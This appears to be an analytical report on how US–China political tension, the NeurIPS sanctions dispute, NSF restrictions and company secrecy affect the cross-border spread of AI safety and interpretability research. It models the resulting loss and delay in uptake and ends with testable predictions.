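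The number of safety papers in the sample rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and only 160 of the 2,182 appeared in the first three years. This seriously limits the use of older data on collaboration, because the field that Gallo and colleagues could observe up to 2021 contained very little of what researchers now call AI safety. Neither Silva nor the Observatory reports how many interpretability papers have authors in both countries, and the share could be higher or lower than in AI generally.

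### Researchers who work abroad

Chinese-educated researchers have long been a large part of American AI research. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and compared the results with an earlier study of the 2022 conference.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
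|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-educated authors in the US for each US-educated author in China | 46 | 30 |

Carnegie defines researchers' origin by where they earned their undergraduate degree. In 2025, 57% of the authors had earned theirs in China. Of that group, 69% worked in China, so about 18% of all the authors had studied there and worked elsewhere. These researchers can read Chinese and often know former classmates in Beijing or Shanghai, so they are an obvious channel for tacit knowledge. The channel runs mostly one way, because very few Americans go to work in China.

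The report also gives the United States a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the gap between where people in the sample had studied and where they worked, so they cover whole careers up to 2025, not just moves made that year.

Carnegie found that among AI researchers working in the United States, the share with Chinese undergraduate degrees rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Yet a computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that his department now struggles to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. The two accounts are compatible because Carnegie counted people who had mostly arrived years earlier, while the professor was talking about those who would normally arrive next. If other departments have the same difficulty, the channel will narrow as the current group ages or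 goes home.

More Chinese graduates are staying in China, which Carnegie attributes partly to tighter American visa rules and partly to better jobs in China's AI industry. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Those jobs would keep some graduates in China even if the US lifted its visa restrictions.

A few institutions have linked the two countries more than their size would suggest. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and researchers around the world adopted the design. Bucknall and colleagues use the laboratory as their main example of how companies have connected AI research in the two countries. Nobody seems to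 have measured how much safety research depends on such links. A laboratory that belongs to an American company and employs Chinese researchers is exposed to pressure from both governments.

### Models that cross without their makers

A researcher can use a model from the other country without contacting anyone there. Silva, who works in Brazil, and a co-author at a research institute in New York sorted the 69,290 papers in their study with two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then checked the results with Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. A count of joint papers would miss the Chinese contribution to this work.

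Interpretability depends on this route more than most research does. About 38% of the safety papers in Silva's sample analysed a model's internals, which outsiders can usually do only if the model is open-weight. If the paper and the weights are both public, researchers in California can test a Chinese method on the Chinese model it was developed on.

Ideas about how to build models travel this way too. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers had invented the neural network architecture behind today's models, but that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had since changed how the industry works. Both exchanges required companies on each side to publish, but not to write papers together.

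### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

Safety researchers publish mainly at general AI conferences, which makes them vulnerable to disputes unrelated to safety. In Silva's sample, 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences. NeurIPS alone accepted about a quarter of all the papers Silva collected for 2025.

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS, which is run by a foundation based in San Diego, published a handbook for authors ahead of its December meeting in Sydney. NeurIPS said in the handbook that it could not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions, and linked to a US government database that included Chinese companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. According to The Wire China, the rule appeared to cover these institutions' collaborators as well. A university researcher with a coauthor at a listed company might therefore have had to drop the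 coauthor or submit the paper elsewhere.

Press reports differed on how many institutions the rule would have barred. The Wire China reported that the database included dozens of Chinese entities, while Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* said the rule referred to a Treasury Department list with about 873. Many of these presumably had no AI researchers, so the larger figure overstates the effect on the conference.

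Within days, some senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged members to disengage unless the organisers changed the rule, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Chinese Association of Automation joined the call for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, accused the conference of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

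NeurIPS backed down after four days. It apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had meant to exclude only institutions on a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The conference handbook still has a section on institutional eligibility that refers authors to US State Department guidelines.

Yicai Global (2026) reported that on 27 March, the day NeurIPS reversed its decision, CAST stopped accepting funding applications from researchers who wanted to attend. CAST also announced that it would not recognise papers from the 2026 conference as representative work in applications for its projects. The Wire China found in mid-April that CAST had not changed its position.

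The ban lasted four days, but the chilling effect lasted longer, and much of it came from the Chinese side. One Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior role in the review process, said many of his peers had decided not to submit papers. They feared officials would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that it would hurt their careers. Another researcher was still undecided and called it a difficult choice, partly because his co-authors worked in different places and faced different pressures. A boycott that binds one author can therefore also affect that author's international collaborators.

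These interviews took place before the submission deadline in May, so they show what people intended to do, not what they did. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) points to continued contact at a senior level. It lists a talk by Tie-Yan Liu of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing at NeurIPS, which runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December. Liu, who previously spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research, is the first serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk in the main hall. One invitation is little evidence of how many ordinary authors stayed away, but it suggests that neither the organisers nor Liu regard the relationship as over.

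Mainland Chinese institutions produced about 44% of the output of the 50 largest contributors to the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026, according to an analysis that Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The figure mainly shows how much a conference would lose if Chinese researchers left. It can't show whether the boycott worked, because researchers had submitted those papers months before the NeurIPS dispute.

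IJCAI, another large AI conference, is a better test. The China Computer Federation had downgraded it, yet Chinese authors submitted more papers than anyone else in 2026, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. A downgrade is a milder signal than CAST's refusal to recognise papers, so researchers may have been more cautious about NeurIPS. Still, the IJCAI case suggests that Chinese authors will accept some official disapproval to publish where their colleagues read, and that a visa refusal is harder to get around.

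NeurIPS has made the travel problem somewhat easier this year by holding parallel events in Paris and Atlanta alongside the one in Sydney. An author who can't get a visa for one country may be able to present in another. But researchers who present in Paris won't meet those who go to Sydney, and the study of the cancelled political science conference found that missed meetings changed who worked with whom.

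The dispute may have a longer effect by encouraging Chinese alternatives. In April, CAST and other national bodies approached organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making the conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the 2026 NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that Chinese researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". A strong Chinese conference would make a future boycott easier because Chinese researchers could earn recognition there, though it would not by itself isolate anyone, since foreigners could attend.

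### Rules, careers and caution

No general American law stops a safety researcher from writing a paper with a colleague in China, but universities often require checks first. Bucknall and colleagues report that universities in countries such as the United States typically expect researchers to consider whether others could misuse the results and whether the partner has military links. Researchers may also have to check names against sanctions lists and consult the list of export-controlled items. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these procedures address the particular features of a technology. A researcher who wants to share a method for detecting deception in a model gets much the same advice as one who wants to share a sensor design.

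Vague advice encourages people to do less than the law allows. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," the public university professor told The Wire China, although his own research is in the public domain. Ren said colleagues worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. These are only two accounts, but they agree with the survey and interview evidence on Chinese-American scientists after 2018.

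The proposed federal funding rule that China Daily described would add a firmer barrier if the government adopted it. It would greatly affect safety research in universities, because five of the ten organisations with the most safety articles in the Observatory's data are American universities, which depend heavily on federal grants.

Chinese researchers face a different kind of pressure. CAST removed a professional reward for submitting papers to NeurIPS, though it didn't forbid submissions, and left researchers to guess how other institutions would treat them. Young researchers probably feel this most, because they need the recognition to get a job or a grant, while an established professor can do without it for one paper.

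This makes it hard to use joint papers as a measure of American policy alone. If collaboration falls further in 2027, the fall will come partly from American caution, partly from Chinese caution and partly from Chinese researchers finding better partners at home, and a database of publications would not distinguish these causes.

### Findings that companies keep private

Some results don't cross the border because they never leave the company that produced them. Large AI companies have models that outsiders can't examine, and whatever they learn from these models reaches other researchers only if the companies publish it.

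In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions apply to readers in the United States as well as in China.

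The withheld evidence concerned the pace of progress rather than a safety method, so it doesn't prove that companies hide interpretability findings. But Anthropic's reason for withholding it could apply to some of those findings. Bucknall and colleagues note that certain safety techniques also make models more capable. They cite training on human feedback, which developers use to make models both better behaved and more useful. A company may therefore keep a safety finding secret for commercial reasons, even if it has no wish to keep it from Chinese scientists in particular.

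Published papers hint at which subjects might be affected. Silva found only 28 papers, about 1% of the safety sample, whose main topic was dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming and deception, or methods for controlling an untrustworthy model. Yet dangerous capabilities and loss of control are central to companies' own safety policies. The count may be low because researchers publish this work in technical reports and blog posts, which Silva didn't include, because they don't publish it due to its sensitivity, or because few people do it.

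The Observatory's data show a similar gap for companies. Microsoft published 326 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, IBM 241, Tencent 162 and Alibaba 125. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek aren't among the ten companies with the most articles. They are younger and smaller than those companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic often publish safety research on their own websites, so a low article count doesn't mean that they do little safety research.

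Company secrecy can also divide knowledge by country. METR, an American organisation, saw evidence that the public did not. If companies show sensitive results only to evaluators and agencies in their own country, those groups will know things that nobody in the other country does, even if no law restricts publication. Historians would then have trouble distinguishing company secrecy from scientific isolation between the two countries.

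### Talks between the governments

The two governments have cooperated much less on AI than their scientists have. Bucknall and colleagues note that an American and a Chinese president first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments need to move quickly for the renewed dialogue to succeed, according to a commentary from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University. The commentary describes the two sides as converging on the importance of safety and cites public remarks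 by the heads of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai. Their shared concern is useful for diplomacy, but it isn't evidence that the companies share technical results.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries agree on goals and pursue them independently, from collaboration, in which they work together. The nuclear agreement was coordination. American and British government institutes have collaborated by testing an AI model together, so that staff in each country could see how the other ran its tests. Washington and Beijing could use an incident channel to warn each other that a model had behaved dangerously, but whether they could also share the method that revealed the behaviour would depend on what each government allowed its officials to send.

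## What the evidence predicts for safety and interpretability findings

Suppose a team in California publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, and a quarter of the people who would eventually use it work in China. If political tension makes people in China 10% less likely to use it, the method loses 2.5% of its users. If a break like the one in 1914 makes them 85% less likely to use it, the method loses about 21%. The general rule is:

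loss of total uptake = *s* × *d*

Uptake means any use of a finding, from citing it to building it into a product. *s* is the share of uptake that would have come from the other bloc, and *d* is the proportional fall in uptake across the border. Nobody has measured either number for AI safety research, so the results below are illustrations.

### How much of its audience a finding would lose

| Scenario, with *s* = 0.25 | *d* | Loss of total uptake | Loss within the other bloc |
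|---|---|---|---|
| Chill | 0.10 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Severance, average after 1914 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Severance, around 1919 | 0.70 | 17.5% | 70% |
| Severance, headline figure for 1914 | 0.85 | 21% | 85% |

The chill in the table is slightly worse than the one after 2016, when the American share of Chinese authors' references fell by about 6.5%. The 85% is Iaria and colleagues' figure for the First World War, and it overstates the fall. The values of 0.50 and 0.70 are based only on the other bloc's share of references.

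The result depends just as much on *s*. China produced 12% of the world's safety articles between 2019 and 2024, but 41% of the authors in Carnegie's sample of the 2025 NeurIPS conference worked there. If *s* is between these two values, a 10% chill would reduce an American finding's uptake by 1% to 4%, and an 85% severance would reduce it by 10% to 35%. The 41% figure is probably too high for an American finding, because scientists tend to cite colleagues at home.

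Total citation counts might not show the loss at all. Authors who can't read foreign work cite other work instead, so their reference lists don't get much shorter. After 1914, the replacements were mostly research from their own country. If two blocs of similar size stopped reading each other, the average paper would lose citations abroad and gain about as many at home.

The loss of uptake in the other bloc matters more than the drop in total uptake, because the United States and China both build powerful AI systems. If only one of them did, it would make little difference to safety whether people elsewhere knew its methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. An accident that engineers in one country know how to prevent could still happen in the other, and it would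 be just as serious.

If a severance cut uptake by 85%, a bloc would still learn of more than 15% of findings, because a team that picks up a result can tell others in the bloc. Suppose 20 Chinese teams would normally have picked up a result, and each still has a 15% chance of doing so after a severance. If the teams act independently, the chance that at least one of them picks it up is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%.

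The calculation fails if a single cause stops everyone at once, such as a blocked website or a company that never publishes. Otherwise it suggests that isolation mostly delays findings, as Gross also observed with wartime secrecy orders. Some findings may still never arrive, since scientists in the Central Powers missed some Allied papers from the early 1920s even after contact resumed.

### What a delay of 100 days means

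In the early 1920s German journals reached Harvard about 100 days late. This was a nuisance for chemists, but AI changes much faster than chemistry did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluator METR, estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The growth during a delay is:

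growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If a safety method took 100 days (about 3.3 months) to reach the other bloc, the best models by then could handle tasks about 1.9 times as long as the best models it was tested on could. With the 500-day delay of 1917, the tasks would be about 24 times as long.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 in 100 days. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

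Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark-based horizon estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If horizons on real work doubled only once a year, they would grow by about 21% in 100 days, and the delay would matter much less.

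Longer tasks also don't make every safety method obsolete. A monitor built for short chatbot answers may fail on an agent that works unattended for a day. But a team that detects deception from a model's activations has to train a new detector for each new model anyway. From abroad, it needs the method for training detectors, which probably stays useful longer than any one detector.

The harm from a delay depends on which way the finding travels. If Chinese models are three or four months behind American ones, an American method that reaches a Chinese developer 100 days late arrives at about the time the developer's own models reach the level it was designed for. A Chinese method that reaches California 100 days late would be applied to models that were already ahead when it was tested and have improved since. If the gap is 3.6 months, those models could handle tasks nearly four times as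 long as the ones on which the Chinese team tested the method.

Slow mail like that of 1917 would not cause a 100-day lag today, because anyone can read a preprint the day it appears. A lag that long would have to come from a company withholding a result, a blocked website, or researchers losing the contacts abroad who would tell them which papers to read.

### Scoring AI safety for fragility

Studies of other sciences suggest four reasons why a field may be fragile. The scores below are judgements based on the figures on AI safety research, assuming that papers still cross the border.

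| Source of fragility | Researchers in China | Researchers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the other country's frontier research | Moderate | Low, but rising |
| Few substitute partners | Moderate | Low |
| Dependence on a few leading people | Unknown, probably high | Unknown, probably high |
| Dependence on the other country's models and equipment | Moderate | Low |

The United States accounts for 30% of the most cited safety articles and China for 16%, so Chinese researchers have more to lose if they can't follow foreign work. Reliance on foreign work did great damage after 1914, when the journals stopped arriving, but by 2019 it had done no measurable damage to Chinese scientists who cited a lot of American research. If a severance blocked access to papers, China's score would rise from moderate to high.

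Substitute collaborators are easier to find in the United States, where most safety papers have no foreign co-author. No country besides the United States and China produces more than 5% of the field's articles, so a Chinese researcher who lost an American partner would probably turn to a colleague at home. There are many more such colleagues now than in 2018, when Chinese scientists in other fields lost American partners.

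Nobody has measured how much AI safety depends on a few people. The field has grown so fast since 2020 that only a small share of today's researchers can have much experience. These few train the newcomers, so a border between the two groups could do damage that wouldn't show up in publication counts for years.

Unlike most scientific equipment, open-weight models can be copied. CERN could shut Russian institutes out of its accelerator, but nobody can take back a model that a university has already downloaded. Access to chips can still be restricted. Bucknall and colleagues note that some advanced safety research needs a great deal of computing power because the models are so large, and that the US government designed its export controls to deny China the most advanced chips. This is why Chinese researchers get a moderate score.

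### Interpretability, evaluations, training methods and verification

Safety findings differ in how easily they spread between countries and in how much governments object to that. Bucknall and colleagues assessed whether geopolitical rivals could work together on four areas: verification, shared protocols, research infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they considered whether joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. They didn't assess interpretability or training methods separately, so the judgements on those below extend their approach.

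Interpretability research depends mainly on access to models. If a team publishes its paper, code and the weights of the model it studied, outside researchers can rerun the experiment and see where it fails, which replaces some of what a co-author would have explained. Losing joint projects should therefore hurt interpretability less than it hurt materials science, where a foreign partner often had the samples or the machine.

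The bigger danger for interpretability is that governments or companies stop releasing model weights. They might do so for safety reasons. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that the risks from an open-weight model spread internationally and irreversibly once it is public, and that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. About 38% of the safety papers in Silva's sample studied model internals, so ending open releases would probably hurt the field more than ending all joint papers. It would also hurt researchers in the developer's own country.

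Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, would be the hardest to share across a hard border. Good tests need techniques that draw out the most a model can do, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that these may improve the model for any purpose. For example, "think step by step" began as a simple prompt, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. A precise score for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a target. A realistic test of cyberattacks may require knowledge of a country's own weak points.

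These problems would exist between friendly countries too, so a harder border would add to existing secrecy. The wartime secrecy orders are a closer parallel than the boycott of German science. Some evaluation research is less sensitive, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on tests for false or biased answers, on evaluating models in many languages, and on the reliability of tests. Contaminated tests are a problem for everyone, since a model scores too well if its training data contained the questions.

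Many training methods, such as training on human feedback, make a model both safer and more useful, so they are hard to classify. Governments may want to withhold these methods from a rival, but the methods spread easily because even a company with no interest in safety will copy one that improves its product. Methods that only make a model safer need the most help to spread. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. A developer gains little commercially from this filtering, so it may adopt the practice only if someone it trusts makes the case. If so, isolation would hold back purely protective methods more than methods that also raise capability.

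Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The formula *s* × *d* doesn't work here, because a method that only one side trusts is of little use to either. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to develop ways to verify nuclear tests, and each could then rely on the results.

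Bucknall and colleagues consider verification suitable for cooperation partly because it can be limited to checking facts that both sides already know. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a partner might build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

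The methods are also immature, especially mathematical proofs that a language model or an agent will behave as specified. Both sides would therefore have to do much of the research together before they could use it in an agreement. Severing ties would stop nearly all of this joint work, although it is among the safest research to share.

### Does the historical evidence apply?

Several things suggest that AI safety would lose less from isolation than the sciences did after 1914. Researchers can download models, and they post preprints and blog articles that no journal boycott can stop. Machine translation has removed much of the language barrier, although translation has not always been enough. American scientists had English versions of the Soviet reports on a radiation belt and still announced it as their own discovery.

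AI could also replace some of the help that colleagues used to provide. Kinniment et al. found that public models complete half of some software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Rerunning an interpretability experiment from a paper and its code is roughly this kind of task, so a team without foreign contacts might recover details missing from the paper. But an agent can't learn from a paper about failed experiments it doesn't report.

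The *Singapore Consensus* states that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so a lack of findings may not be the main obstacle to safer AI. A company that doesn't use the methods it already knows loses little by missing a new one.

Other evidence suggests that the loss could be large, because links between research communities often depend on a few people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias. It found that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Removing the 400 best-connected people from the network of 4,564 authors reduced the share of collaborations outside an author's own group from 16.9% to 9.3%.

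This study examines a divide between two research fields, not two countries. But if US–China links in safety research have a similar structure, a policy that frightened a few dozen people could cut many of those links, and this would be hard to foresee from the total number of joint papers.

Companies also withhold results, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence behind METR's assessment. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which leaves them better off than inventors in 1943, who didn't know which patents the government was hiding. But they still can't use that evidence, and preprints and translation don't help with findings that nobody posts.

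Many Chinese scientists in the United States reported feeling afraid in 2021, which is another reason to expect a larger loss. If fear affected each person equally, it would do more damage in AI than in most sciences, because Chinese-educated researchers make up such a large part of the field.

Stanford SCCEI reports an experiment in which US scientists were less willing to fund a proposal with a Chinese partner in all four fields tested, which were batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science. The experiment didn't cover AI directly, but it would be surprising if AI were an exception, since politicians discuss it as a contest with China.

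The arguments for a small loss are compatible with those for a large loss, because the first are mostly about reading and the second mostly about people and publication. If relations chill further, published findings will most likely still cross the border with a *d* of perhaps 0.10 or less, while joint work falls much further. Co-authorship between the two countries has already dropped by about 20% in recent years, with larger falls in the most sensitive areas of engineering, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*.

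A *d* of 0.50 or more would require something that blocks papers, code or models. None of the American measures now under discussion would block published work, though a Chinese block on foreign websites could.

### Open, closed or selective

In November 2026 Brookings asked experts whether the United States should become more open or more closed to China in scientific discovery. On AI safety, a third option is to share some topics and withhold others.

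The best argument for openness is that each country could be harmed by the other's accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that rivals therefore have an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It compares this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It also recommends including Chinese experts in existing safety forums.

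The *Singapore Consensus* shows that such meetings are possible. Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei, and they say rivals can share much safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. The Quincy Institute adds that if the United States cuts ties, it loses sight of what Chinese scientists are doing, which matters more now that China leads in many areas.

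Those who favour restriction answer that most AI safety methods are harder to separate from the underlying technology than locks are from nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early versions of these locks, called permissive action links, were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. It would be hard to say the same of a method for training frontier models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable, so even cooperation on safety could strengthen China's position. A country that is ahead gives away more than it gets from such cooperation.

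Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence official, disputes the idea that the United States needs China to solve global problems. In a discussion published by the National Academies, she said that China always acts in its own interests and that collaboration should be based on transparency and reciprocity, but she did not call for ending collaboration altogether.

A practical weakness of restriction is that its benefits and costs both depend on *d*. If Chinese researchers can still read the preprint, a ban on joint papers protects little of what it contains. If they can't, they miss the safety findings too. The best reply is that a ban stops the transfer of tacit knowledge, which a preprint doesn't carry and which a rival may find most useful. Chinese scientists published fewer papers in top journals when they lost American partners, which supports this reply but also shows that the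 ban would work by making science worse.

A single country also can't impose it effectively. Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links* (2023) describes an earlier Brookings report, which called existing AI research ties with China "unsustainable" but warned that controls would fail unless Europe joined. Some European AI experts doubted that cutting ties was the best way to avoid depending on Chinese technology.

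According to RAND's history, the United States found it harder to share nuclear safety technology with China and Pakistan than with the Soviet Union, even when circumstances favoured sharing, because it had little experience of dealing with those two countries. This is a warning for supporters of both openness and restriction, because a government that closes its contacts now may be unable to share a method later, when it urgently wants to.

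Selective sharing is meant to keep those contacts while protecting the most sensitive work. The Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* proposes labeling projects green for low risk, yellow for risks that researchers can manage, and red for work ruled out on security grounds. Scientists and research security officers would sort the projects themselves instead of relying on vague federal advice.

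Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai want something similar, according to Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*. They call for continuous dialogue and clearly defined boundaries between security and development. For AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues' assessment supplies a first draft of the list:

- Verification and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, would mostly be green.
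- General evaluation software and tests for bias would be green or yellow.
- Tests of cyber or biological weapons skills, and the techniques for drawing those skills out, would mostly be red.
- Interpretability is not on their list. Work on open-weight models would probably be green, since outsiders can already do it.

The categories are hard to define clearly. A researcher who isn't sure whether a project is yellow or red may drop it, and the classification would cause the overcaution it was meant to prevent. Nobody has tested whether scientists behave differently under such a scheme. But in the grant experiment, most scientists who hesitated over a Chinese partner wanted safeguards rather than rejection, so clear conditions might win back much of the lost support.

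Selective sharing fits the evidence best, because a chill makes researchers give up more collaboration than the formal rules require, and clear boundaries are the obvious remedy. But American policy is moving towards selecting by institution and country, not by topic. On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) told scientists that it would forbid them to use its money for work with organisations on the government's restricted lists (Hsiao (2026), in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). The NSF had previously decided case by case, and the ban also covers those organisations' employees (Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

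The lists cover hundreds of Chinese institutions but not Tsinghua, according to ifeng's *美国科研新规损人不利己* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*. When the NSF announced the policy, it was unclear whether co-signing an independently written paper or talking openly at a conference would count as collaboration. Under this policy alone, an American professor could study cyberattacks with Tsinghua but not verification with a listed university.

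The proposal from the White House budget office is broader. A 2011 law bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China, and the proposal would extend that ban to all federal funding, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an account of a *Washington Post* report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It would also give political appointees control over research grants, according to Song (2026) in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the *Post* analysed were negative. Congress delayed the rule from October to December, and McLean (2026), in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*, still described it as a proposal on 7 December.

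### Predictions that new data could refute

The NSF ban may become the first natural experiment that covers AI safety research. It has a date, a list of affected institutions, and an important institution not on it. The predictions below assume that papers, code and open-weight models keep crossing the border.

1. Joint US–Chinese safety papers will fall by a larger percentage than the citations each country gives the other's safety research. If citations fall just as fast, reading depends on personal contact more than recent studies suggest, and the losses after 1914 become a better guide.

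2. American researchers with NSF grants will write fewer papers with listed Chinese institutions, and somewhat fewer with Tsinghua. Suppose that over two years their joint papers fall by 40% with listed institutions, by 15% with Tsinghua and not at all with European partners. The 15% would measure the chill, and the other 25 points the ban itself. If work with Tsinghua holds steady, there was no chill. A general rule against working with China would ruin this comparison, because it would cover Tsinghua as well.

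3. Chinese citations of American interpretability papers will hold up better for studies of open-weight models than for studies of closed ones, relative to the years before the ban. If both fall equally, access to the model was not what kept the findings moving.

4. A finding's first use in the other country will not fall much further behind its first use at home. If the average gap grows by 100 days or more, the warning about delay was right, even if the finding eventually gets as many citations as before.

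5. The most cited researchers will lose the most, as will projects that the foreign partner led. If the losses are spread evenly, AI safety doesn't depend on a few leading people in the way that other sciences did.

6. American researchers of Chinese descent will reduce their citations of Chinese safety papers more than their colleagues do, even if they have never had a co-author in China. If there is no difference, the fear that followed 2018 has not carried over to this field.

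Citations miss many practical uses, so researchers could also count model downloads and reuse of published code, which hosting companies record. AI papers usually appear within a year of the work, so databases should hold enough of them by the end of 2027 to check the first two predictions. The prediction about leading researchers will take longer to check, because it takes years to see which papers were the best.
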